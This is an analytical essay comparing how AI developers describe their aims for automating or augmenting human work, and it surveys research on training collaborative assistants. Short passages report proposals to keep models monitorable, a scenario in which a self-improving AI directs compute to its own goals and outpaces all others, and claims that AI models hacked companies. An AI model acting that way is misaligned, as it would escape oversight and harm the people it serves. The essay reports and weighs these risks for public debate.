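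OpenAI made a promise in April 2026 that might apply if it ever gave up on augmentation. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists five principles, of which empowering people is the closest to augmentation, and promises that the company will be transparent about when, how and why those principles change. But he also writes that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

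### AGI in the Charter and in the three goals

The 2018 Charter still defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is compatible with the June sentence, because the definition doesn't require systems to outperform humans at all such work, and it concerns what they can do. Systems that outperformed humans at 51 per cent of the work would meet the definition, although the Charter doesn't say whether to measure that share by tasks, jobs or the value of the output.

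Even so, the Charter's definition of AGI describes automation much better than augmentation. It refers to autonomous systems and compares what AI and people can each do separately, so how much they could achieve together doesn't affect whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The Charter sets the goal that AGI benefit all of humanity, but doesn't require OpenAI to build systems that work better with a person than alone. People could benefit from a machine that does their work if they received enough of the proceeds.

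The June plan's second goal, to accelerate the economy, fits either aim. Altman and Pachocki want everyone to have an opportunity for a "meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates, and that share could come as wages, dividends or public payments.

Their third goal is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Under the Charter's definition, each person would get a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This would greatly increase what individuals could do, but it would also make their labour hard to sell, since any employer would have the same kind of system. Altman may mean something milder. In the October livestream he described a personal AGI as something that connects to many tools and services to help with work and personal life, and he called the term AGI "hugely overloaded". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives another definition, AI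 systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention autonomy or work.

Altman said on the livestream that stating a goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 was more useful than trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The wording of that goal is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI is trying to build than anything it says about AGI.

### The changing description of the automated researcher

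Pachocki announced in the livestream that OpenAI wanted to have a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" by March 2028. He also called it a "fully automated AI researcher". Altman repeated the date on X the next day and added that "we may totally fail at this goal" (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The press took the target to mean full autonomy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the system would run independent research projects.

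The word "fully" was still in use the following March, when Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI had made such a researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. Pachocki spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center".

In June, Altman and Pachocki dropped the word and described a system that would "accelerate and increasingly automate" research while remaining steerable, accountable and connected to people. They wrote that by March 2028, AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They did not mention the earlier wording or explain the change.

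OpenAI's wording changed again in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) says the goal is an automated AI researcher that "can work under human supervision". It keeps the date of March 2028, reports strong progress, and says OpenAI has already reached its interim goal of an automated research intern. It also says that people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The word "still" indicates that OpenAI is describing who makes these decisions now, and it does not promise that people will keep making them.

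"Supervision" implies less human involvement than "in tandem" does. Researchers who work in tandem with a system share the work, whereas a supervisor may only check on it occasionally, like the person who directs fifty agents. Almost any automated system can work under supervision, as factory robots do. A system could deliver a large project autonomously and still have a supervisor, so the September wording is closer to October's than it looks.

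### A new aim, a lower forecast or a softer tone

The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* presents the June plan as a retreat from fully autonomous research, but leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. OpenAI may now be trying to build something different, it may want the same system but expect less of it by 2028, or it may have only softened its wording.

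A change of aim is the least likely of these. OpenAI put the automated researcher first among its three goals in June and was still pursuing it in September. Most of the supposedly new ideas had already appeared in the October livestream, in which Altman said OpenAI had once imagined AGI as an "oracular thing in the sky" and now wanted to create tools with which people would make the future. Pachocki also reserved goal setting for people. The April principles don't necessarily show a change of aim, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) finds that they put less emphasis on AGI than the Charter does and more on who holds power. A company can care more about who has access to a system without changing what the system does.

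The June statement doesn't establish that OpenAI lowered its forecast, because it predicts something different from the October one. There is a better case for this reading, since a "significant fraction" of research is less than all of it and "may" is a cautious word. But in October Pachocki predicted what a system would be able to do, while in June he and Altman predicted how much of OpenAI's research AI would do. A fully automated researcher could exist in March 2028 and do only a third of the research because OpenAI lacked the computing power to run more copies. The October target also came with a warning that it might fail, so it was never a confident prediction of complete automation. By September OpenAI was reporting progress towards the original date, so a technical disappointment is unlikely to explain the June wording.

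The remaining difference is tone, which OpenAI had reasons to soften. According to a second-hand summary on gentic.news, Altman told CNBC that the industry had failed to explain how people would stay in control, and he called AI companies' talk of destroying all jobs "terrible". The Decoder offers a commercial explanation for another part of the plan, the promise to turn AI into tools people can use. OpenAI had set up a subsidiary to send engineers into companies and fit AI into their existing work, and customers might not be adopting AI fast enough to support the revenue growth it needed. OpenAI also has an interest in telling people they will still be needed at work, because it sells to them.

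OpenAI was also preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public. On 8 June, the same day it published the plan, it announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent the American securities regulator a draft of the document a company must file before such a sale. Fortune (2026) mentioned the plan in its coverage of the filing. The shared date is weak evidence that the two were connected, since OpenAI wrote that it was announcing the submission because it expected the news to leak, and that it had not decided when to go public. It is also unclear which message would have pleased investors. They might welcome a company that sounds responsible, but many would be buying shares in the hope that its AI will do a great deal of paid work.

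The change was therefore mostly in tone, though expectations may also have been lowered somewhat. Pachocki gave further reason to doubt that the aim had changed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases the essay in which he did so, saying that Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and thinks developers have so far mostly steered progress towards it.

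OpenAI's position on danger did develop after June. In September the company wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a rapid version was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It also said it would slow or stop the development of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and cited a partial pause in training that July. This is a specific action that would set back OpenAI's own work, but the company decides for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

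### The November proposal

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that wanting to empower people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far its abilities exceed theirs. The limits would change over time, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

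Their concern goes beyond the usual worry that AI will have the wrong goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. So giving AI good goals would not be enough, and people would also have to be able to follow what it was doing. They therefore want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor their models.

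To measure capability, they favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower score. Faisal reports that Pachocki, who had suggested the measure a week earlier, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses what a model gains by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal is for limits relative to people, but no score obviously marks the point at which a model is, say, twice as capable as a person.

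The proposal is more specific than the June sentence because it names a kind of limit, a candidate measure and a condition for going further, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which leaves it unclear how OpenAI would behave if other companies refused.

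In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows the proposal's title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, because nobody can break an evolving limit that has no starting value. It is less fair to the proposal as a basis for negotiation, since the companies could set the numbers later.

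Even with the numbers filled in, the limits would restrict how capable AI becomes, not how much work it does. Suppose the companies agreed that no model could be more than slightly better than the best human expert in any field. A model at that limit would still outperform almost everyone at almost every job that uses a computer, and the agreement would not stop employers from giving it the work. The proposal addresses the danger that Altman and Pachocki saw in full automation, but not the prospect that people would find full automation unfulfilling.

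## How other AI developers describe their aims

Meta rejected full automation as a goal before OpenAI did. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a short letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct superintelligence towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. He said Meta would instead give each person a superintelligence to use for whatever they valued.

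Four questions make developers' statements about their aims easier to compare: who sets the goals, who does the work, what counts as progress, and who the customer is. The first two can have different answers. Someone who tells an agent to write a report and then reads it has set the goal but done very little of the work. The definition of progress matters because developers improve what they measure. The customer matters because the buyer of an AI system is often the employer of the people whose work it does.

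### Invention and automation at Meta

Zuckerberg developed the idea in an August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, which predicts that superintelligence will contribute more through invention than through automation. He reasons that a person can only ask so many questions in a day, but AI could invent an unlimited number of valuable things for them. He expects employment to grow over time, in a larger number of smaller companies, provided that people's abilities grow at least as fast as automation does. He expects "a much harder transition" if the labs that focus on automating knowledge work take the lead.

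His economic argument is that computing power will always be finite, so using it to automate an existing job means giving up something else. This is Simon's comparative advantage again, with computing power as the scarce resource. Suppose an hour of computing is worth $100 when used for an invention and $30 when used to replace an office worker. Its owner will choose the invention, but once the promising inventions have all the computing they can use, the owner will use the next hour to replace the office worker.

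Meta's plan for sharing out computing power could also favour automation. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more. An employer who would save 30 dollars by replacing a worker would outbid a person willing to pay 5 dollars for help with a hobby.

Invention can itself be automated. Zuckerberg describes AI that will test and refine hypotheses over weeks or months, and if it does so alone, it automates a researcher's job while inventing something. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, inventions bring labour back into production only when they create tasks that people do better than machines. Zuckerberg suggests some future jobs, such as designing custom toys in a one-person studio or formulating personalised treatments as a "personal biologist", but doesn't explain why a superintelligent agent would need the person.

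One of Zuckerberg's thought experiments shows how much automation his vision allows. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Clients would gain a great deal, but human lawyers would have little work left. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would recognise this as a case in which automating one person's work augments another's. Meta's vision therefore differs from the one Zuckerberg rejects mainly in who directs the AI and who benefits, and much less in how much of the work AI does.

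Zuckerberg also makes an exception to the principle that people set AI's goals. He thinks that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't let the AI direct substantial computing power will fall behind, and that an AI doing this is "by definition" advancing its own goals. He wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing the "significant majority" of it to people's goals.

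Zuckerberg recognises the danger that one system could overtake all the others combined. By his own figures, this might happen even if everyone else held most of the hardware. He supposes that a self-improving system could get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If it had 10 per cent of the computing power and kept that gain to itself, it would have 10 units of intelligence against 0.9 for everyone else, or about 92 per cent of the total. To avoid this, people's own agents would have to receive the improvements quickly.

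The Associated Press article *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes a reply to the essay from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He said that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment". He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something exponentially smarter than people, when AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favours controllable tools.

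If Aguirre is right about control, giving everyone a superintelligence would not put anyone in charge. The hacking incidents show that developers can't reliably contain their current models, though they don't prove that developers never will. Zuckerberg argues that many agents with different owners would keep each other in check, which assumes that each agent does what its owner wants. He says people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so developers will have solved this problem if billions of people are using and scrutinising them. But people often adopt products with faults they can't see, so widespread use would be weak evidence that the agents do what their owners want.

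Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg about the value of open-source AI, which anyone can examine and modify, but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta, which builds for individuals, with labs that build for companies and governments. Lane's point is that an individual with a personal agent may still depend on one very large company.

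### Models that organisations own

Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, has a different reason for keeping people involved. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, which the company published in July 2026, gives its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". The argument is based on the kind of knowledge that work requires. A chef creating a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display uses know-how that outsiders can't easily read and that changes with every day's results. The company borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners failed because they lacked this scattered knowledge, which more intelligence would not have supplied.

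Thinking Machines accepts that AI can advance quickly without people in fields such as chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed, people can state it exactly, and no knowledge is hidden from the machine. Elsewhere it expects AI to need the knowledge of people who are still doing the work. This is a better foundation for partnership than Licklider's, which depended on computers being inflexible. It would hold even for a very intelligent machine, provided the machine had no other way to get that knowledge.

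Thinking Machines does not oppose automation in general. "What a machine does reliably on its own, it should do," it writes, and it trains models meant to compete at the frontier. Under this rule, people's share of the work shrinks as machines become more reliable. But the company would still leave it to people to decide what is worth wanting and making, no matter how good machines became.

Thinking Machines objects that METR's time horizon, a measure of AI progress, doesn't measure what people and AI can do together. But the company says a lab can't measure this by itself, and that each organisation has to decide whether AI sharpens its judgment and helps it reach its objectives. That may well be true, but it leaves outsiders with no public score to show whether Thinking Machines is succeeding.

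Thinking Machines intends to serve organisations that own a model and keep adapting it to their work. It argues that a lab that sells everyone the same model gains by absorbing what makes each customer distinct, whereas its own business does well when customers keep their advantages. This protects a customer from its competitors but doesn't necessarily protect its workers' jobs. For example, a restaurant that trained a model on three years of its chef's decisions might be able to replace her with a cheaper cook who followed the model's instructions.

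The company could reply that her knowledge would keep changing, so the model would become outdated without her. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 put expert craftsmen back on its production lines because people needed skill and knowledge to teach the machines. One carmaker's decision shows that a highly automated firm can have a reason to keep experts, but such a firm might need only one craftsman to teach machines that do the work of fifty.

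Microsoft makes a similar offer to organisations. In June 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a service that lets them adapt Microsoft's models to their own work. Suleyman explains in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that the models train in simulated workplaces, which he compares to training gyms, and learn from the steps and decisions that make up an organisation's work. In a speech the same day, he told developers that a model tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the firm's tasks at a tenth of the cost (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026).

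He also said that "only you control the resulting model", but "you" here means the organisation. An employee whose decisions helped to train the model may have no say in how the firm uses it. Suleyman describes Microsoft's ultimate goal as AI that serves people and organisations and does not replace them. If a firm used its tuned model to halve its staff, it would still control the model, and it is unclear whether Microsoft would count this as a failure, because the AI would have served the organisation by replacing people.

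In November 2025, Suleyman introduced Microsoft's goal of "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised AI that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". It would mostly consist of systems for particular fields, with real restrictions on their autonomy. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. This is one of the few statements from large developers to accept a tradeoff, though Suleyman does not say how much capability Microsoft would give up or which restrictions it would keep if competitors had none.

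Suleyman's main example fits automation as well as it fits augmentation. Microsoft's medical system correctly diagnosed 85 per cent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors reached about 20 per cent at best and ordered more expensive tests. Suleyman concludes that doctors would welcome the extra support. But these figures compare AI alone with doctors alone, so they don't show whether a doctor's involvement would improve the system's diagnoses.

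### Forecasts of automation

In February 2026, three months after promising to support human roles, Suleyman told the Financial Times that he expected AI to fully automate most of the computer-based tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That period ends between February and August 2027.

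The forecast and the promise can both be sincere. Suleyman predicted that most tasks would be automated, and an occupation can survive that if demand for its work is elastic enough. He may also expect other companies to do much of the automating. And he can predict automation without wanting it, just as a doctor can predict that a patient will get worse.

AI developers are less detached than the doctor, because they build the technology whose effects they predict. Microsoft, for example, sells Copilot, a widely used AI tool for office work. If a company forecasts mass automation, sells the tools for it and does not change its products to prevent it, an outsider can reasonably conclude that the company accepts that result. The company would give better evidence of a different aim by giving something up, for instance by delaying an agent that customers wanted mainly so they could dismiss staff.

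In the best-known forecast of this kind, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He presented this as a warning and said companies and governments should stop sugar-coating what was coming. Yet Anthropic sells agents that do such work. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project ‘Macrohard’, eyes software disruption* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork as able to carry out a range of computer-based tasks autonomously.

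Zuckerberg writes that he doesn't understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". Anthropic's long-standing answer is that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. On this view, job losses are a side effect that Anthropic foresees but does not aim at, and it has decided to go ahead despite them.

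In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also described the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which each system could take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it autonomously, like a capable employee. He thought comparative advantage would keep people useful for some time, because even if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would become more productive at the remaining 10 per cent. In the long run, he wrote, AI might become so broadly effective and cheap that comparative advantage would no longer protect them.

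Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but its research is more precise about autonomy. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the company, ranks systems by ability and, on a separate scale, by role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more of these roles possible, but the paper allows that a less autonomous role may suit some tasks better. Developers can use the scale to state how much autonomy they want, but it doesn't specify how much Google wants.

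### Companies that want full automation

A few companies have been much more direct. Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, announced in 2025 that it would develop simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which draws on The New York Times, quotes Tamay Besiroglu, one of Mechanize's three founders, as wanting to get there "as fast as possible". The company started with software engineering.

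Mechanize wants its simulations to cover everything people do at work, including handling tasks with no clear standard of success, coordinating with colleagues and changing priorities when something goes wrong. METR's November tests found similar abilities lacking. Mechanize expects most of AI's value to come from ordinary labour, and contrasts this with Amodei's vision of geniuses in a data centre. Fortune reported that the company's launch material used total wages worldwide to indicate the size of its market. That measure makes sense for a company that wants to replace workers, since employers would save those workers' wages.

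Mechanize and Microsoft state different aims, but both want models to learn by practising a job in a simulated workplace. Mechanize describes this as a route to full automation, while Microsoft's Suleyman presents it as part of a plan to build AI that does not replace people. The method can serve either aim, so using it does not show which one a developer has.

Core Automation has the same ambition for AI research. Jerry Tworek left his job as vice-president of research at OpenAI in January 2026 and founded the company to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. It is still small compared with frontier developers. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that the company closed a first round of $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and that in May 2026 it was in early talks to raise another $300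 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion.

*前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, a Chinese-language article by 许, reproduces an interview in which Tworek describes how the lab works. People still produce most of the ideas, and agents carry out the experiments. He says that agents follow clear instructions very well but usually produce poor ideas of their own. The lab therefore aims to run experiments faster, and cutting one from a month to a day would be a thirtyfold gain. Tworek roughly estimated that human researchers would remain important for at least two years, though the headline presents two years as all the time they have left.

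Tworek wants the lab to be a model for other companies. Each would have a central AI holding all the company's information, and employees would connect to it as users. He imagines that once companies no longer needed human labour, people would live like ancient Greek philosophers, talking and exercising all day and trying to become great in mind and body without any economic reason to. He calls this human augmentation. Engelbart wanted to augment people so that they could solve difficult problems, which nobody would need them to do in the future Tworek describes.

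Elon Musk's Macrohard began at xAI, the AI company that SpaceX acquired in February 2026. Musk presented it as a joint project with Tesla to emulate the functions of software companies. xAI's Grok model would act as a "navigator" for a Tesla agent that watched a computer screen and operated the keyboard and mouse. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the project was on pause after its leader left weeks into the job.

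SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale that June still included the project. The *S-1/A* defines Macrohard as a platform under development to "augment human operation of computers" and also to "create a fully AI-operated software company". The platform might do each for different customers, but a company run entirely by AI would have no people operating computers. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reported that SpaceX's May filing described the project as in its "very early stages", and that SpaceX and Tesla had not settled the financial terms or who would own the technology.

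SpaceX has continued to build AI for work. Peers reports in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that it released Grok 4.5, a model for coding, agentic tasks and knowledge work, with the coding-tool company Cursor. In August, Musk told employees that Grok would train on the "sum total" of SpaceX's information, including their own contributions, and called the employees its "parents". Hong (2026) notes in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that although Meta talks about empowerment, it began recording employees' clicks and keystrokes in April to teach agents office work.

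*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, while Musk sidelined internal projects such as an image generator. Much of SpaceX's hardware therefore serves Anthropic's and Google's aims.

### The four questions compared

The table gives whatever answers each company's statements provide. It leaves out Anthropic and Google DeepMind because Amodei's forecasts and DeepMind's scale describe what AI might do more than what either company wants.

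| Developer | Who sets the goals | Who does the work | What counts as progress | Who is the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Individuals, except where AI improves itself | Personal agents, often with their owners | New inventions and abilities for individuals | Individuals and small businesses |
| Thinking Machines | People and organisations | Machines where they are reliable, otherwise people and AI together | What people and AI achieve together | Organisations that own their models |
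| Microsoft | People and organisations | AI tools under human oversight | More capability, within limits on autonomy | Mainly developers and organisations |
| Mechanize | AI would at least reorder priorities | AI | How much of ordinary work AI can do | Presumably companies that train AI |
| Core Automation | Researchers, for now | Agents, under researchers' direction for now | Faster research and more automated companies | Eventually, other companies |
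| SpaceX (Macrohard) | Unclear | AI, though people would operate computers in some uses | AI that can run a software company | Unsettled |

Meta, Thinking Machines and Microsoft all put people in charge of setting goals, as OpenAI does, and even Core Automation relies on people for direction for now. Far fewer developers name any work that should stay with people once machines can do it well. Thinking Machines reserves for people the decisions about what is worth wanting and making. Suleyman wants AI companions to support human connection and never replace it, but an employer could not use either position to decide which jobs to keep.

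Setting goals can also involve very different amounts of work, because most goals at work come from somebody else's larger goal. For example, a health ministry that wants fewer deaths from a disease might pay a laboratory to find a drug, and the laboratory might ask a chemist to make a certain molecule. The laboratory's managers would set the AI's goals if it replaced only the chemist, but the ministry would set them if it replaced the whole laboratory. A developer could truthfully say in both cases that people set the goals, but in the second case everyone at the laboratory would be out of a job.

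## How building AI to assist people differs from building it to work alone

Two developers who both say that people will set the goals can still make different choices about what to reward in training, what data to collect, how quickly the system should respond and what to count as a good result. These choices are better evidence of a developer's aim than its essays are, though outsiders can see only some of them.

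### What training rewards

To train a system to work alone, a developer can give it a task *x*, wait for the finished output *y*, and reward it for quality:

reward = *Q*(*y*, *x*)

*Q* may come from tests for computer code, a marking scheme or another model that acts as a judge. The agent may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files and running programs, but it gets responses only from the computer, and no person has to use or understand its output.

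To train a system to work with people, a developer can reward the result that the two reach together, less what it cost the person to get there:

reward = *Q*(*z*, *g*) − *k* × (the person's effort)

*z* is whatever exists at the end of the exchange, *g* is what the person wanted, and *k* is the weight the developer puts on the person's time. This reward is harder to use because the model usually can't observe *g*, and *z* depends on how the person responds. The developer therefore needs people, or a substitute for them, in the training process.

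Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) built such a substitute in *CollabLLM*. They argue that chatbot training usually rewards each reply by itself, which gives a model little reason to ask what the user meant. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and a correct answer scores 1. A model that answers immediately is right half the time and scores 0.5 on average. If it asks first and is then right 90 per cent of the time, it averages 0.8, even after a deduction of 0.1 for the extra exchange. A judge who saw only the next reply would probably prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question.

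Their method therefore scores a reply by what happens afterwards. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the model's next reply and *f* the rest of the conversation, then

score of *m* = average of *R*(*h*, *m*, *f*) over the likely continuations *f*

Another model plays the user to produce the continuations. It is given the goal, imitates the style of the user's earlier messages and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. *R* has three parts: how close the final document, program or answer comes to a reference solution, a deduction for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

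In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes it immediately, but also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user asked for. The trained model first asks about details, such as which word-splitting tool to use. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the premature program, but the questions scored much higher on the new measure.

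Wu and colleagues used this score to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With simulated users, its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 11 to 16.5 per cent. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised accuracy to 12.5 per cent. They then had 201 paid participants write a document with an anonymous assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and participants spent 10.4 per cent less time.

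Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. A separate test found a similar fault. The trained model answered clear questions directly only 72 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent, though it also asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent.

Asking good questions also differs from sharing the work. In these experiments, the person mostly supplies requirements and the model does most of the writing. If the measure left out engagement, the highest-scoring conversation would be one short question followed by a finished product.

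Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, try to increase a person's empowerment without using the person's goal at all. Empowerment in this field means how much information someone's actions carry about what happens later. A programmer has much more of it when their next word could take a program in many directions than when they are typing a standard line that anybody could predict. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had already proposed increasing empowerment as an alternative to guessing what people want, and tried it with people operating a simulated machine by remote control.

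Ellis and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for choosing training examples. They take an existing program, cut it off at a random point and have a model estimate how predictable the rest is. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation, of *i* tokens (words or parts of words), for which

−log₂ *P*(next *i* tokens, given the program so far) < *η*

With the threshold *η* at 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. If the next three tokens each have a probability of 0.95 and the fourth is an even choice between two, the continuation's probability after each token is 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.43. The assistant learns to stop after three tokens so that the programmer makes the choice.

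When another model played the programmer, assistants trained this way nearly tripled the success rate on competition problems, compared with assistants given ordinary training on the same programs. Eighteen human programmers then compared one of them with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens at a time, and 14 preferred the trained one. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's.

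The study with real programmers supports restraint in an assistant more than it supports handing control back to the programmer at each decision. Its threshold of 4 allowed any continuation with a probability above one in sixteen, so a training example could run past three 50/50 choices before it stopped. The programs also came from a model, so the assistant had learned to predict a model's choices. Programmers might prefer a quieter assistant without solving more problems.

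Ellis and colleagues also devised a score for comparing assistants. An incorrect program scores zero, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

where both counts refer to the person. If the assistant writes a correct program of 1,000 tokens and the person only reads it, the score is 0.90. If the person writes 200 of those tokens and reads the other 800, it falls to 0.84. Like the deduction in CollabLLM, this treats the person's work purely as a cost. That is reasonable for a tool that saves time, but a developer who optimised for it would be rewarding the model for leaving the person less to do.

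### Finished products and records of work

Unger and Narayanan trace much of the difference to data. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings might produce another in the same style, but it couldn't guide anyone through making one, because a finished painting contains no record of the sketches and revisions. They call such a system a black box, in contrast to the white box agents they propose. They add that people may not understand a model's steps even when they can see them, because the model may not approach the task as a person would. Showing the steps is not enough, so white box agents depend on records of how people do the work.

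Programmers have left such records in enormous public collections of code, with the history of every change, but lawyers, doctors and most scientists have not. Unger and Narayanan think most professions are now like the imaginary world in the thought experiment, where coding agents produce only machine code. They want to give each profession the equivalent of source code and a history of changes.

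Unger and Narayanan note that some companies, such as Mercor, exist entirely to collect these records. The records suit both aims because a series of drafts shows how to get from a poor document to a good one. A model trained on a lawyer's drafts contains the lawyer's knowledge whether the developer trains it to go through all the drafts by itself and deliver the last, or to show each draft to a lawyer and explain what it changed.

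Rewarding how a model works, as well as its results, can also make it better at working alone. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company trained its November model on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. In many of them, a grader judged how the model approached the problem as well as whether the code passed its tests. The company reports that the model now considers changes carefully and checks its work without being asked. Both habits are as useful in an unsupervised agent as in a programmer's assistant.

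Records of people working together would be more clearly suited to training AI to assist. They would show when a partner at a law firm interrupted a junior colleague, what the junior asked, and which points the partner wanted to decide personally. Successive drafts might omit all of this. But a model could still learn from these records to predict the partner's answers instead of asking for them.

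### The tasks people want help with

A developer that wants to assist people also has to decide which tasks to build for. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from their own occupations. Workers tended to associate the tasks most exposed to AI, as measured by patents, with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks with relationships and meeting people. So the common hope that AI will take the drudgery and leave the interesting work may be wrong, at least for work on a computer.

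They also asked 197 developers what character they would give an AI system for the same tasks. The developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination, while the workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. Most of these developers had ordinary jobs in software, data or IT, so their answers are limited evidence about the people who train frontier models. But such developers often build the products that workers use.

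People who enjoy a task may still want help with it. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea et al., 2025) surveyed 860 software developers at Microsoft. They already used AI heavily for coding and testing, which are central to their work, and wanted it to improve. They also wanted AI to take over more chores, such as documentation, but to have a limited part in mentoring. They prioritized AI they could understand and steer, so that they would stay in control. Some of their preferences may have changed since the survey in July 2025, because agents can now finish much longer tasks. But AI developers could not have learned these preferences by measuring which tasks AI does well.

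### Speed and the room left for a person

A developer also has to decide how people will use the system. A long unattended run needs little more than a place to type the request and a place to deliver the result. Working with a person requires something closer to conversation, which is difficult when the agent is slow. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, a research announcement from May 2026, quotes another developer's account of its own frontier model. That developer reported that the benefits were "less clear" when people used the model interactively, that some found it too slow, and that long autonomous runs brought out more of its ability. Such results give a developer a commercial reason to make its next model even better at running alone.

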